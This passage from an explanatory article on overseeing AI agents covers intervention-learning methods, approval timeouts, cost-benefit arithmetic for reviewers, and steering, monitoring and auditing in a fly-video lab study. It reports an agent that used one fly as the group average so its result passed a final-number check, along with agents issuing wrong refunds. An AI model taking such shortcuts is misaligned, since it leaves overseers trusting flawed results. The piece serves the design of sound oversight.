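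They also made the task easier in ways that a company can't always copy. Two of the researchers did the blocking themselves, and they chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. Many harmful actions by a software agent still look harmless at the last moment. The Blocker also learns from the overseer's approvals, so if the overseer approves most of the dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the Blocker will learn to approve them too.

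Later methods are designed to get more from each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a successor for agents that control physical machines, describes an earlier approach called RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The agent learns mainly from the fact that someone stepped in, so the person's correction doesn't have to be especially good. But if the person steps in late, the penalty may fall on the wrong action, as in the TAMER example.

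*UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. The second agent keeps learning alongside the first, whereas the Blocker learned from a fixed set of decisions. A person can still take over if needed. This design could save people from watching constantly, but they might then be less ready to take over when the second agent fails.

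### What an agent can do while it waits

When an agent asks for approval and nobody answers, it has four main options:

- It can wait. This is usually right for a payment or a permanent deletion. The agent should first reach a point where it can stop safely, because pausing halfway through a database update could leave the invoices inconsistent.
- It can do reversible work, such as preparing the repair on a test copy and running the tests. The work may be wasted if the programmer rejects the plan, and a nearly finished repair may make her more reluctant to do so.
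- It can take a safe default, which is a fallback that the company has chosen in advance. An automated car can slow down while it asks the driver to take over. The billing agent could hold the affected invoices and leave the rest alone. Holding every invoice would be a poor default if customers then missed a payment deadline.
- It can proceed and let someone review the result later. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes this arrangement for an AI system that answers students' questions, with tutors reviewing the conversations afterwards. It suits mistakes that are cheap and easy to correct.

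Before the run, the company should choose among these for each kind of action. The agent should not treat silence as approval. If the programmer does not answer within a set time, the request can go to a colleague with the authority and knowledge to decide.

Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose the agent asks at 9 a.m. to delete a table of test records, and the programmer approves at noon. If someone copied real orders into the table between those times, her approval no longer covers what the agent will delete. Before acting on a late approval, the software should check that nothing relevant has changed since the request, and request approval again if something has.

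### When waiting is worth the cost

Waiting for a reviewer helps only if she might catch the mistake. The average saving is

chance of a loss × size of the loss × catch rate.

Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10,000 loss. Waiting for a reviewer who catches half of such mistakes saves 0.01 × $10,000 × 0.5 = $50 on average. Waiting for one who catches only 13.6 per cent, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, saves $13.60. If the delay costs $20, the company should wait for the first reviewer but not the second. Waiting breaks even at a catch rate of 20 / (0.01 × 10,000), or 20 per cent.

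This doesn't mean that proceeding is a good idea. The following table adds another option, in which the agent first makes a backup that costs $5 and reduces the possible loss to $500.

| Choice | Average loss from mistakes | Cost of delay or backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed at once | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Wait for a reviewer who catches 50% | $50 | $20 | $70 |
| Wait for a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $86.40 | $20 | $106.40 |
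| Make a backup, then proceed | $5 | $5 | $10 |

The backup is much cheaper than either reviewer, but many actions have no equivalent of a backup. Without one, the agent should not take the action unreviewed if it is worth less than $100 to the company. Even with the better reviewer, the action is worth taking only if its benefit is more than about $70.

Delay often costs more the longer it lasts. If it costs $20 an hour, it is worth waiting up to two and a half hours for the reviewer who catches half of the mistakes, but only about 41 minutes for the one who catches 13.6 per cent. A longer wait can also produce a better answer. If the programmer would catch 13.6 per cent of such mistakes late at night and 50 per cent the next morning, waiting until morning saves an extra $36.40 before subtracting the cost of the delay.

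The rule leaves out the reviewer's time and her false alarms. If she wrongly refuses 5 per cent of acceptable actions and each refusal costs $100, the average saving falls by about $5. The rule also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 as the same as a certain loss of $100. That is reasonable for a company that takes many such risks and can afford the occasional loss, but not when the loss would bankrupt the company or injure someone. For those cases, the company should set a fixed rule that the agent must wait.

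### Before, during and after a run

A company depends less on a quick answer if people also do useful work before and after the agent needs one. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes three ways of overseeing agents: steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether coding agents could analyse videos of fruit flies in a way scientists would accept.

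Steering means setting an agent's limits and giving it guidance before it starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much guidance to include. A short prompt gave the agent the goal and the data, while a long one added intermediate steps and helper code. The long prompt could reveal so much of the method that researchers could no longer tell from the agent's success whether it could do the analysis itself. But in one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt. The billing company isn't testing scientific ability, so it has less reason to withhold guidance, but an employee still has to spend time writing it.

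To monitor an agent's analysis of how flies walk, a researcher called Ryo checked a plot. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on the plot should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, Ryo can tell without reading the agent's record that something has already gone wrong. But the plot does not reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot may still look plausible.

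This is a good example of a quick check, although the team usually examined its agents' results and records afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. The billing company could do something similar by showing a running total of refunds next to the total for cancelled orders. If the totals diverged, the programmer could stop the agent before reading any of its code.

The team audited how the agent had reached its result and found a mistake that a check of the final numbers had missed. The agent was supposed to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed, then averaging across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range.

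Such reviews can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Their cases show that each of the three practices can reveal problems that the others miss. But the cases come mainly from one laboratory and lack data on how often each practice caught problems, so they can't show which one prevents the most harm.

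*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates real-time oversight, which stops or changes an individual output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which changes the AI system or the way people use it to prevent future harm. A late audit mostly helps with systemic oversight. If an agent has sent wrong refunds, the audit may lead the company to correct the agent's instructions, but it comes too late to stop those refunds.

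The damage an agent does before an audit depends on how often it repeats the mistake. Even OpenAI, with its very large number of users, took from Thursday to Sunday to recognise the problem with its GPT-4o update. If the billing agent issues 40 wrong refunds a day and the company notices after nine days, it has 360 to correct. With a limit of £50 per refund, the company could still lose £18,000. Adding a limit of £500 a day would reduce this to £4,500, and reaching that limit every morning would suggest that something was wrong.

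The company also has to be able to undo an action for longer than it takes to discover the mistake. If it keeps backups for seven days and discovers the fault on the ninth, it will have no clean copy of the billing database. Even a backup from before the fault may not be enough, because restoring it would erase nine days of genuine orders. The company therefore needs a record of each change the agent made, with the old value, so that it can reverse the wrong refunds and keep the orders. For faults that appear only in the monthly accounts, it has to keep that record for more than a month.
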